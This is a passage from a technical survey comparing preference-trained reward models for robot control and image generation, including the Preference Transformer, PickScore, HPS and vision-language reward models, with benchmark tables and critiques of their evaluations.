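Training adjusts all these parts at once by minimizing the usual cross-entropy loss on people's choices. The network has to learn the weights from choices between whole segments, because nobody labels single steps or marks the decisive moments. Training took less than ten minutes on one graphics card for a maze task with 1,000 comparisons.

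Once fitted, the reward model labels the data for policy training. For each step, it takes that step and the 99 before it as input, and its last $\hat r_t$ is the step's reward. Labeling does not use the importance weights.

### What happens when the weights drop out

A small example shows why this omission could matter. Suppose a person compares two segments of three steps each, and the fitted model gives them these values:

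| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Step rewards | 0, 0, 3 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |
| Weights | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Weighted score | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Plain sum | 3 | 3.6 |

Segment A might show a robot that does nothing useful until it grasps the cup at the end, while segment B shows one that hovers near the cup throughout. A's weighted score is 1.2 higher than B's, so the model predicts that the person prefers A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.2})\approx0.77$. But policy training adds up the step rewards without the weights, so B gets 3.6 and A gets 3. Discounting by 0.99 per step barely changes these totals (3.56 and 2.94). A reward model can therefore predict a person's choice correctly and still lead policy training toward the behavior the person rejected. This is an inference from the formulas of Kim and colleagues, who do not report such a case.

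How often this happens depends on how the network splits a score between weights and rewards, which the comparisons do not determine. If segment A had equal weights and step rewards of 0, 0 and 7.2, its weighted score would still be 2.4, so the predicted probability and the loss would not change. But the plain sum would rise to 7.2, and the policy would earn more for A. The problem does not arise when weights are equal everywhere, because the plain sum is then always proportional to the weighted score.

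The weights that Kim and colleagues plotted were far from equal. In a successful maze run, the step reward rose as the robot got closer to the goal, while the weight spiked when the robot turned toward it. In a failed run, the weight spiked when the robot flipped over. The policy received only the step reward, without the weight that emphasized the turn.

Multiplying the weights back in would be an imperfect solution because each weight is relative to the other 99 steps in its segment, so the same step can have different weights in different segments. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in policy training to future work.

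Hejna and Sadigh (2023) raise a related objection in *Inverse Preference Learning*. They consider it theoretically inconsistent to train a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on a non-Markovian reward, because these algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Kim and colleagues had tried to give the policy some history by adding the previous step's predicted reward to its input, but the average score fell from 49.35 to 37.79 on the maze tasks and from 83.72 to 76.91 on the running tasks. They suspect that the algorithm's settings, which its developers had tuned for ordinary rewards, caused the drop.

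### Results with human and scripted labels

Kim and colleagues tested their reward model offline, so the policy learned from a fixed set of recordings and could not try out its own actions. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged robot (Hopper) or a two-legged robot (Walker2d) has to move forward without wasting energy. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. The researchers labeled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of segments per dataset themselves, spending at most two hours on each dataset.

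"Preference Transformer: Modeling Human Preferences using Transformers for RL" compares its reward model with two baselines: a feed-forward network that scores each step separately (the Markovian model) and an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. Both baselines add up their step rewards with equal weight. Each of the three reward models was used to train policies with the same algorithm, implicit Q-learning, in eight runs per dataset. The paper also repeats the comparison with a scripted labeler, a program that always picks the segment with the higher total reward according to the benchmark's own reward function.

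| Tasks | Labels | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Task reward, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | |
| Robosuite | Human | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |
| Robosuite | Scripted | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | |

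For AntMaze and locomotion, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The Robosuite figures are success rates in percent. With human labels, the Preference Transformer more than doubled the scores of both baselines on AntMaze and came close to the scores from training with the task reward on locomotion. On Robosuite, it led the Markovian model by less than two points, while results for single tasks typically varied by four points or more between runs.

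Human labelers and the script often disagreed. In one pair, the script picked the robot that was closer to the goal, even though that robot was lying on its back, and the human labeler picked the other one. Kim and colleagues conclude that tests with scripted labels can mislead, and this example supports that conclusion. It is weaker evidence that human judgments depend on history, because the current state shows that the robot is on its back, so a Markovian reward could penalize it too.

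The scripted results for AntMaze raise more doubt about the explanation. The scripted labels follow the plain sum exactly, with no memory and no special moments, yet the Preference Transformer still led the Markovian model by 24 points, compared with 29 with human labels. Most of its advantage in the mazes therefore seems to come from something other than describing human judgment better. Kim and colleagues suggest that history helps the network produce a reward that guides the policy better, which would still be a good reason to use the model.

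Kim and colleagues also compared maze agents directly by watching pairs of recordings without knowing which reward had trained which agent. They preferred the Preference Transformer's agents to those of both baselines. They had also supplied the labels, so the test measured agreement with a small group of robotics researchers. They had chosen researchers as labelers because they expected crowd workers to give noisier answers.

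The best evidence that the reward should take history into account is a double backflip. The Hopper robot trained online, collecting new experience as it went. The researchers judged 100 new pairs in each of three rounds, and the robot learned to rotate twice in a single jump. An agent with a Markovian reward failed to learn this. The result fits the theory well, since the reward has to reflect how many rotations the robot has already completed. However, the evidence is a video demonstration without a measured success rate.

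### How much the architecture contributes

Hejna and Sadigh questioned whether such a large network was needed. They trained a Markovian model on the same human labels, tuning it carefully and augmenting the data with random subsections of the labeled segments. This augmentation only suits a model that scores each step separately. On one Hopper dataset, the model scored 70.20, up from the 11.56 that Kim and colleagues had reported. That dataset had accounted for about 18 of the 21 points by which the Preference Transformer led on locomotion. The retrained model averaged 79.7 on Robosuite, above the Preference Transformer's published 74.7.

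Their own method, Inverse Preference Learning, has no reward network. Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the total discounted reward $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, the reward can be recovered as

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

For example, if $Q$ is 10, the next state's value is 9 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the implied reward is 1.09. Hejna and Sadigh insert this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the Q-function directly on the comparisons. Since comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, the implied rewards could drift upward without limit, so the method also penalizes large ones. Without the penalty, the score on the same Hopper dataset dropped from 73.57 to 10.41. Inverse Preference Learning beat the Preference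 Transformer's published results on five of eight datasets with less than a tenth of the parameters (about 279,000 against 2.9 million).

The comparison was not quite even. Hejna and Sadigh tuned their Markovian model but copied the Preference Transformer's scores from the original paper, where Kim and colleagues had kept the network small for speed and noted that more layers and longer training could improve it. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reran both models and found that choices such as how to normalize the reward could change the scores considerably. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PrefMMT*, also ran both, with only 100 human comparisons per dataset. The average scores on the four locomotion datasets show how much the result depends on who trained the baseline:

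| Who ran the test | Markovian | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | 87.8 | not rerun |
| Gao, Fang and colleagues | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 69.5 | 83.0 |

The Preference Transformer's advantage has held up better in the mazes. Hejna and Sadigh's main comparison leaves out AntMaze, but Zhao and colleagues measured 41.08 for the Preference Transformer and 17.30 for the Markovian model on it, a gap similar to the original one. Careful tuning and training on subsections might also help the Markovian model in the mazes, but these experiments do not show whether they would.

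The maze and locomotion recordings come from a public collection called D4RL. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi et al., 2025) cites earlier work showing that policies can score well on D4RL even with incorrect rewards. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behavior, so good recordings can make up for a bad reward. The large differences in AntMaze suggest that the reward did matter there, but high locomotion scores are weaker evidence of its quality.

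Gao, Shi and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. With 100 comparisons, the Preference Transformer had an average success rate of 34%, compared with 45% for the Markovian model, and did worse on seven of eight tasks. On one sweeping task it failed completely, while the Markovian model reached 40%. With 200 comparisons it was still behind on six tasks. The researchers think the larger network is probably too complex for some of these tasks. On present evidence, a transformer is worth trying when the goal depends on earlier events or when a robot has to navigate a maze, but a small network may well be the better choice for simple arm tasks with a few hundred labels.

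### Later models for control

PrefMMT, the model of Zhao and colleagues, processes states and actions in separate transformers and then lets each sequence attend to the other. "Multimodal" in its full name refers to these two inputs. The network outputs one reward per step, and the segment's score is the unweighted sum of these rewards. Any emphasis on decisive moments must therefore be in the step rewards, which the policy also receives. The reversal in the example above cannot arise from discarded weights.

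PrefMMT averaged 56.42 in the mazes, compared with 41.08 for the Preference Transformer and 48.78 for the task reward. On four Meta-World tasks it reached 73%, while the Preference Transformer, the LSTM and the Markovian model scored between 62% and 64%. Separate importance weights are evidently not necessary for good results. But Zhao and colleagues also changed the rest of the network, so the gain cannot be credited to the plain sum alone.

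Both transformers still have a smaller mismatch between reward-model training and policy training. During reward-model training, the reward for the fifth step of a segment depends on five steps of history. During policy training, almost every step has a full window of history, which only the last steps of the training segments come close to having.

Hindsight Preference Learning, a method by Gao, Fang and colleagues, uses what happens after an action rather than what came before it. It is based on the observation that people judge an action by how it turned out. Someone who watches a person buy a lottery ticket and win will prefer that clip, but rewarding ticket buying in general would be a mistake. The paper illustrates this problem with a small test. A risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad state 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state.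 In the four comparisons used, the risky action wins more often than its true odds justify. A Markovian model gave the risky action too high a reward in almost half of 500 runs, although it predicted all the labels correctly every time.

Hindsight Preference Learning fits a reward that depends on the state, the action and what followed. It then averages this reward over likely futures, which it learns from a large set of unlabeled recordings, and trains the policy on the average. For example, if a risky action has a 10% chance of ending well, with a reward of 1, and a 90% chance of ending badly, with a reward of −1, its average reward is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-1)=-0.8$. This is lower than the reward of 0 for a safe action. To make the averaging practical, a transformer compresses each future into a short vector. The transformer uses a reversed mask, so it sees only the current and later steps.

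The averaged reward depends only on the current state and action, so it satisfies the assumption that Hejna and Sadigh noted in standard algorithms. On a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, using recorded human demonstrations, the method scored 70.9, against 11.2 for the Preference Transformer and 14.1 for the Markovian model. But averaging also removes the Preference Transformer's main advantage. If the state doesn't record how many flips the robot has completed, a reward based only on the current state and action cannot depend on that number.

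In 2025, Gao, Shi and colleagues revisited the question of which steps matter by plotting learned rewards for a task in which a robot closes a box. The Markovian model's curve was almost flat. The Preference Transformer's curve varied more but still differed substantially from the true reward. The researchers blame the Bradley-Terry loss, which they say stops separating two segments once the preferred one scores higher. Strictly, the loss's gradient only shrinks, from 0.27 at a score difference of 1 to 0.05 at a difference of 3, but they are right that a model can satisfy the loss without learning which steps decided the choice.

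Their method, Search-Based Preference Weighting, takes the weights from an expert demonstration. For each step in a labeled segment, it measures the distance $d_t$ to the most similar step in the demonstration and sets

$$w_t=\frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(-d_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

If a segment had only two steps, at distances of 0.2 and 1.6, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12 at the researchers' best setting of $\tau=0.7$. The weights enter the same weighted sum as in the Preference Transformer, but the reward model is a small Markovian network. With one demonstration and 100 comparisons, the method averaged 62% on the eight Meta-World tasks, against 45% for the same kind of network without weights. In a test with 200 labels from experienced annotators, it closed the box in 56% of attempts, against 19% for the Preference Transformer. However, the method needs a person or existing policy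 that can already perform the task.

Search-Based Preference Weighting also uses its weights only to fit the reward model, so the mismatch with policy training remains. The same paper tests an alternative from Verma and Metcalf's Hindsight PRIOR that avoids this mismatch. It scores a segment by the plain sum of its rewards and adds a second loss that pushes each step's reward toward its weighted share of that sum. For example, a total of 3 with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would give target rewards of 0.3, 0.3 and 2.4. The policy then receives rewards that already include the weights. This version did worse on all three tasks tested, with 37% success against 75% on the sweeping task with 200 comparisons. Gao, Shi and colleagues suspect that the two losses conflict. The mismatch exists in theory, but neither paper measures how often it misleads a policy.

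*PEARL* (Liu, Du et al., 2024) addresses the need to collect new preference labels for every task. It matches recordings from a new task with recordings from an old one and transfers the old labels to the matching pairs. Some transferred labels will be wrong, so the reward model also estimates the uncertainty of each reward. The tasks must share the same set of actions, so this method applies much less widely than writing a new sentence for CLIP.

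*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao et al., 2024) presents a platform for collecting feedback from crowd workers. It was used to label datasets for 30 tasks, with two rounds of filtering to remove unreliable answers. People can also use the platform to mark the decisive steps in a recording, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door. These marks directly provide the information that the Preference Transformer is meant to infer from comparisons.

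### The same loss applied to text

Reward models for language models use the same approach, with a prompt and an answer in place of a segment. A transformer reads the prompt with each of two answers, gives each answer a single score, and learns from people's choices through the Bradley-Terry loss. Transformers were already the standard choice because these reward models start from pretrained language models. Since the score covers the whole answer, there are no step weights to lose, and the language model trains on the same score that was learned from the comparisons. The drawback is that a single score does not show which sentence made an answer better or worse. Hejna and Sadigh show that when a whole answer counts as a single action, Inverse Preference Learning reduces to a method that Rafailov and colleagues developed at the same time, which trains a language model directly on comparisons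 without a separate reward model.

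## CLIP models trained on people's choices between images

The Bradley-Terry loss can also train CLIP itself. Researchers have mostly done this for text-to-image generators, which turn a written prompt into a picture. Each item people judge is a single image, so it does not matter that CLIP does not capture motion, which hampers it on robot tasks.

CLIP similarity is a poor guide to which images people like unless the model has been trained on people's choices. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023) compared six image generators by human ranking and by average CLIP similarity to the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came first by CLIP similarity but fourth in the human ranking. CLIP learns from web captions, which describe what a picture shows but seldom how good it is, so its training data contains little information about quality.

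### From similarity to a preference score

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application for collecting people's choices between images. A user writes a prompt, receives two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The resulting dataset, also called Pick-a-Pic, contains 583,747 training comparisons from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. Unlike paid labelers, these users judged images they had requested themselves.

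The reward model, PickScore, keeps CLIP's two encoders. Its score for a prompt $x$ and an image $y$ is

$$s(x,y)=T\;E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y),$$

where $E_{\text{txt}}$ and $E_{\text{img}}$ are the encoders and $T$ is the scale that CLIP learned in its original training. A softmax over the two scores, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with images in place of segments, gives the probability that the user prefers each image. Up to a constant, training minimizes the same cross-entropy loss that Christiano and colleagues used for clips of behavior.

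Suppose two images have cosine similarities of 0.27 and 0.25 to the prompt, and $T$ is 100. The scores are 27 and 25, so the model gives the first image a 0.88 probability of being chosen. If the user chose it, the loss is 0.13. If the user chose the other image, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the encoders to bring that image closer to the prompt and push the first one away. If the user marked a tie, training pulls the two scores together.

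Kirstain and colleagues trained a large CLIP model this way in less than an hour on eight graphics cards. They also tried using the other images in the batch as negative examples, as in CLIP's original training, but accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.2%.

PickScore scored 70.5% for agreement with users' choices on 500 held-out comparisons, each with a different prompt from a different user. The same CLIP model without preference training scored 60.8%, and random guessing scored 56.8% because the measure gives partial credit for ties. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because human experts scored 68.0%, but those experts were the researchers' own friends and colleagues and did not know what the users had hoped to see. In a more practical test, PickScore and CLIP each selected the image they scored highest from 100 generated for each prompt. Human raters preferred PickScore's selection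 in 71.3% of cases.

### HPS v2 and ImageReward

An open web application gives researchers little control over the data. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's comparisons use a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. They instead hired 57 contractors and collected 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images, which came from nine generators and a set of real photographs. Five of the generators appear only in the test data, so the test also checks the effect of input shift.

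Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence. In the public collection they started from, 15% of prompts include the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and some combine conflicting styles, such as Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism. They then trained a CLIP model on people's choices between the resulting images. The reward model is called HPS v2 and the dataset HPD v2.

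ImageReward uses the same kind of loss with a different encoder, BLIP. CLIP combines image and text only in the final dot product, while ImageReward combines them earlier through cross-attention, which lets the model use parts of one input when processing the other, so it can match a word with a particular part of the image. A small network then outputs the score. Trained on 136,892 comparisons from 8,878 prompts, ImageReward predicted 65.1% of held-out choices, against 54.8% for CLIP similarity. A CLIP model trained on the same comparisons reached 63.0%, which suggests that most of the gain came from the human choices and only about two points from the encoder. Two of Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on only 65.3% of pairs, which left little room for improvement.

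Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, later put the three reward models through the same tests. The figures are the percentages of human choices each model predicted:

| Reward model | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | HPD v2 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 without preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 |
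| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 |

PickScore leads HPS v2 by almost seven points in predicting the choices of Pick-a-Pic's users, but trails it by 3.5 in predicting those of the contractors. The two groups had different tasks, so neither model is better overall. The percentages are also hard to compare across columns because HPD v2 includes many easy pairs, such as images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 against those from the much weaker GLIDE. Annotators agreed on those pairs 93.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for pairs from two versions of Stable Diffusion.

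### What the choices add, and what CLIP keeps

Training CLIP on people's preferences clearly makes it favor more visually appealing images. When PickScore and CLIP each selected one image out of 100, a separate model of visual appeal rated PickScore's selection higher for 68.5% of prompts. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes favors a prettier image over one that follows the prompt more faithfully. PickScore also ranks any two images the same way for every user, even when their tastes differ. To account for these differences, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate rewards for 631 of the most active users in Pick-a-Pic.

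Training on people's choices helps much less with spotting artifacts, such as an extra limb or a bent tennis racket. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with a visible flaw. HPS v2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, barely better than chance. ImageReward did so in 68%. People surely dislike extra limbs, but, as with clips of behavior, a choice doesn't show which detail decided it, and color or composition may often have mattered more.

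Other limits come from CLIP itself. Its text encoder reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ignores the rest. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 22,000 image captions averaging 150 words. Each caption was paired with an incorrect copy, made by a change such as altering a color, number or spatial word, shuffling the sentences, or attaching the end of another caption. In 43% of the pairs, the change came after the first 77 tokens, so the CLIP score stayed the same. Over all pairs, the median cosine similarity between image and caption fell only from 0.303 for the original captions to 0.294 for the incorrect copies.

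PickScore and HPS v2 keep CLIP's text encoder, so they should have the same limitation, although neither was part of this measurement. It matters little for one-sentence prompts like those in HPD v2. If the prompt is a paragraph describing a scene in detail, the last few requests may not affect the score.

Short prompts also cause problems. A prompt's single vector can record that it mentions a dog, a cat and the color red without recording which animal is red. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that vision-language models can treat a caption as an unordered bag of words. They also tested CLIP on 160 difficult prompts that specified objects, counts, colors and positions. A generator made twelve images for each prompt, and an object detector checked whether each one matched it. A random pick passed 76.5% of the time and CLIP's pick about 79.5%, while a perfect selector would have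 reached 95.6%. With so few prompts, CLIP's three-point gain could be partly luck. Training on choices between images might teach a CLIP model to count better, but its score would still be the dot product of two vectors, which limits how much of this detail it can capture.

### Training generators on the score

Training the generator on the score demands much more of the reward model than picking the best of 100 finished images, which leaves the generator unchanged. Xu and colleagues trained a diffusion model this way. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, 40 in their case. From about step 30, ImageReward could tell good images from bad ones. Their method therefore stops at a random step after that, predicts the finished image, scores it, and adjusts the generator to raise the score. They mixed in the generator's original training loss to keep it from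 overfitting quickly.

Hong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to study what happens when an image generator keeps being optimized for a reward. They trained Janus-Pro, which comes in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on several rewards for about 3,000 steps each. With HPS v2 as the reward, the HPS v2 score and a separate aesthetic score rose at first, while measures of whether the image matched the prompt fell. Soon after step 1,200, the quality measures began to collapse. The pictures became garish and over-saturated. Some showed duplicated limbs or distorted tennis rackets, and one showed a human body merged with a bear's head.

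GPT-4o graded the results on a separate benchmark. For the 7-billion-parameter generator, the scores were:

| Training reward | Aesthetics | Realism | Consistency with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.553 | 0.547 | 0.434 |
| HPS v2 | 0.653 | 0.475 | 0.416 |
| HPS v2 and object detector | 0.676 | 0.570 | 0.478 |
| HPS v2 and ArtifactReward | 0.582 | 0.661 | 0.426 |

Training on HPS v2 alone made the images prettier, less realistic and slightly less faithful. But the smaller generator improved on all three scores, with realism rising from 0.355 to 0.452. It started from a much lower level, so even a flawed reward may have been able to improve it. A language model graded the images in both cases, which is weaker evidence than human ratings.

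Broken shapes also appeared when Hong and colleagues trained with only the object detector as the reward, or only a larger model that judged whether an image fit its prompt. Neither these rewards nor CLIP reliably penalized them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation: reducing many human criteria to one number favors surface traits that are easy to measure, and an optimizer can exaggerate those traits more easily than it can improve the image.

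Saturated colors can appear even without training. Ma and colleagues repeatedly selected the highest-scoring image, added noise to it and generated new versions. When they used PickScore for scoring, this produced excessive saturation and images that didn't fit the prompt. Selecting once from 100 images had helped, so the damage seems to depend on how long the search continues.

To counter reward hacking, Hong and colleagues add a reward called ArtifactReward. They ask a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probability of "no" as the reward, after tuning the question's wording on about 200 labeled images. Realism rose well above the untrained generator's level, but aesthetics were somewhat worse than with HPS v2 alone. Stopping training early is simpler, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this only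 avoids the collapse and leaves its causes in place. As of August 2026, *PAST* (2026) still described reward hacking in image generators as unresolved.

### Larger vision-language scorers

Newer reward models often replace CLIP with a vision-language model that can also generate text. HPSv3, the 2025 successor to HPS v2, uses Qwen2-VL-7B to process the image and prompt together, then passes the result to a small network that outputs a mean and a spread for the score. Training averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the range of likely scores, so the model can represent uncertainty about pairs on which people disagree. The new dataset, HPD v3, has 1.17 million comparisons and includes high-quality photographs and images from recent generators.

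On HPD v3's own test set, HPSv3 predicted 76.9% of choices, over 11 points more than the best CLIP-based model, PickScore (65.6%). HPS v2 predicted 65.3% and plain CLIP 48.6%. HPSv3's lead was much smaller on the older test sets. It predicted 72.8% of choices on Pick-a-Pic, against PickScore's 70.5%, and 85.4% on HPD v2, against HPS v2's 83.3%. Part of its large lead on HPD v3 may therefore come from training on newer images.

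Ma and colleagues separated the effect of the data from that of the model by training three models under the same conditions:

| Starting model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPD v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

CLIP trained on the new data still scored below PickScore, even on HPD v3. The 2-billion-parameter version of the newer kind of model did worse than CLIP on three of the four test sets. The improvement came with the 7-billion-parameter version. The spread in the score contributed little on HPD v3, where the same model reached 76.3% without it. The shared training conditions may not have suited all three models equally well, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain.

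Larger scoring models also miss artifacts. UnifiedReward, another vision-language model trained to score images, gave both images the same score in 92 of Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs. With each tie counted as half correct, its accuracy was 65%, slightly below that of the much older ImageReward.

Prediction accuracy may not be the right basis for choosing a scorer. Li and colleagues trained small scoring layers on top of Qwen3-VL to rank real captions above altered copies, using no human preference labels. One layer learned from alterations that barely changed the CLIP score, and another from those that changed it most. The two layers scored almost the same on a general reward benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed by 6.4 points at recognizing descriptions of things not in the image.

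They then trained scoring layers on a generator's own images, which the object detector had marked as successes or failures. On the 160 difficult prompts, images picked by the 8-billion-parameter version passed 5.4 percentage points more often than randomly picked ones, while CLIP's picks passed three points more often. Two model sizes were trained this way, and the one that selected better images did worse on a benchmark of human judgments.

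## Vision-language reward models trained on robot videos

Robotics researchers have replaced CLIP with newer vision-language models, as HPSv3 did. These models have learned from web data what a drawer looks like and what "open" means, while a Preference Transformer that takes only states and actions starts without this knowledge. They can also process two images or a whole video together, which CLIP's image encoder cannot. Researchers build on this pretrained knowledge by training the models with comparisons or progress labels that cover robot behavior from start to finish.

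### A vision-language model as the labeler

A pretrained model can be left unchanged and used to answer the questions that people answered for Christiano and colleagues. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with large vision-language models such as GPT-4V and Gemini. While the policy trains, a program stores its camera images. At intervals, the program draws random pairs of images and sends them to the model with a one-sentence goal. In the first query, the model describes both images and compares how well they achieve the goal. In the second, it receives that description and returns a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no discernible difference. The program discards the pairs labeled −1, fits a reward network to the others with the Bradley-Terry loss, and rescores all the stored experience.

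Each segment here is a single image, so the reward can't reflect movement any better than a CLIP reward can. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the method to tasks where images show how well the robot is doing.

They use comparisons because they consider direct scores from pretrained models noisy and inconsistent. They tested this on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and carrying a glass of water. Every method received only a sentence and camera images.

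| Method | What the pretrained model supplies |
|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | A label for which of two images is better |
| Direct score | A number from 0 to 1 for one image, which a reward network learns to predict |
| CLIP score | Cosine similarity between image and sentence |
| BLIP-2 score | The same, from a different image-text model |
| RoboCLIP with text | Similarity between a video of the whole episode and the sentence |

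Wang and colleagues report that RL-VLM-F substantially outperformed the alternatives. Its advantage over CLIP and RoboCLIP may come from its more capable model as well as its use of comparisons. Its advantage over direct scores from the same vision-language model is stronger evidence that comparisons help. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the model's comparisons, much as Inverse Preference Learning does with people's.

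RL-VLM-F's labels looked much weaker in a later test on real robots. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, gave GPT-5 mini the final frames of two recordings and asked which better achieved the goal. When the recordings showed the same task done well and less well, the model picked the better one in 55.5% of cases, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. When they showed different tasks, it was right in 65.1%. Two of the researchers had also worked on RL-VLM-F, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. But their version used one query instead of two and never counted "no difference" as correct, whereas the original method discards such pairs.

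### Scoring videos without robot training

Other methods prompt a pretrained model with the whole video. TOPReward, published in 2026, prompts Qwen3-VL-8B to judge whether a recording completes the task and uses the log-probability of the answer "true" as the reward. An earlier method, GVL, gives a model the frames in shuffled order and prompts it to estimate how far the task has progressed in each. Without shuffling, a model could give plausible answers by counting frames, because progress in a successful recording rises with time.

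The usual test of such rewards has the same weakness. It measures the correlation between reward and time in successful recordings, and a stopwatch would get a perfect score of 1. Liang and colleagues therefore also test whether a reward ranks failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task correctly. Their measure is Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{N},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs in the right order, $D$ the number in the wrong order and $N$ the number of all pairs. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. Random scores give about 0.

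On recordings from scenes that none of the tested models had trained on, TOPReward's correlation with time was 0.40 and its rank correlation was 0.13. GVL, using GPT-5 mini, reached 0.21 and 0.19. These figures come from the developers of a competing model, but the results in *VLAW* are consistent with them. Qwen3-VL-4B needed training on success labels from the robot's own attempts before its judgments were reliable enough to use.

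### RoboReward and its manufactured failures

Further training needs examples of failure, but most large robot datasets contain mainly successful demonstrations. *ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) created examples of failure from successful recordings without filming anything new.

One technique changes only the instruction. If a robot has put a pepper in a pot, the video becomes a partial success for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure for an instruction to clean the pot. The other cuts the video short under the same instruction, so the robot appears to stop partway. A vision-language model then checks each example against a scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met) and rejects doubtful ones. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after a simulation test in which policies trained with learned progress scores did much better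 than those trained with learned yes-or-no judgments of success.

The RoboReward training data also includes recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people run robot policies on real tasks and score their progress. RoboReward 4B and 8B are versions of Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on the resulting 45,072 examples. Both models learn from scores rather than comparisons and give each episode a single score.

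People checked the label of every one of the 2,831 episodes in the accompanying benchmark, RoboRewardBench. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on it and measured the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. The table shows eight of the models, and the general models among them are from 2025.

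| Model | Error on the full benchmark | Error on RoboArena episodes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, no further training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, no further training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

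RoboReward 8B ranked first, ahead of much larger general models, but its results were uneven, with an error of 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot.

The ranking also favors RoboReward because the same procedure produced the manufactured failures in its training data and in the benchmark. The human check removed wrong labels but did not make the failures more natural. On RoboArena, which contains real failures, the further training reduced the 8B model's error by only 0.079, compared with 0.227 overall. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the episodes but counts as one of many subsets in the overall score.

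Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model without manufactured failures, using only RoboArena and successful demonstrations. The overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, worse than with no training, while the error on RoboArena fell slightly, from 0.806 to 0.797. They conclude that a general reward model needs failures from many robots and scenes. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation is that every demonstration in the reduced training set had the top score, so the model could learn to always give those scenes a 5. The experiment shows that the manufactured failures correct this bias, but not that they help with natural failures.

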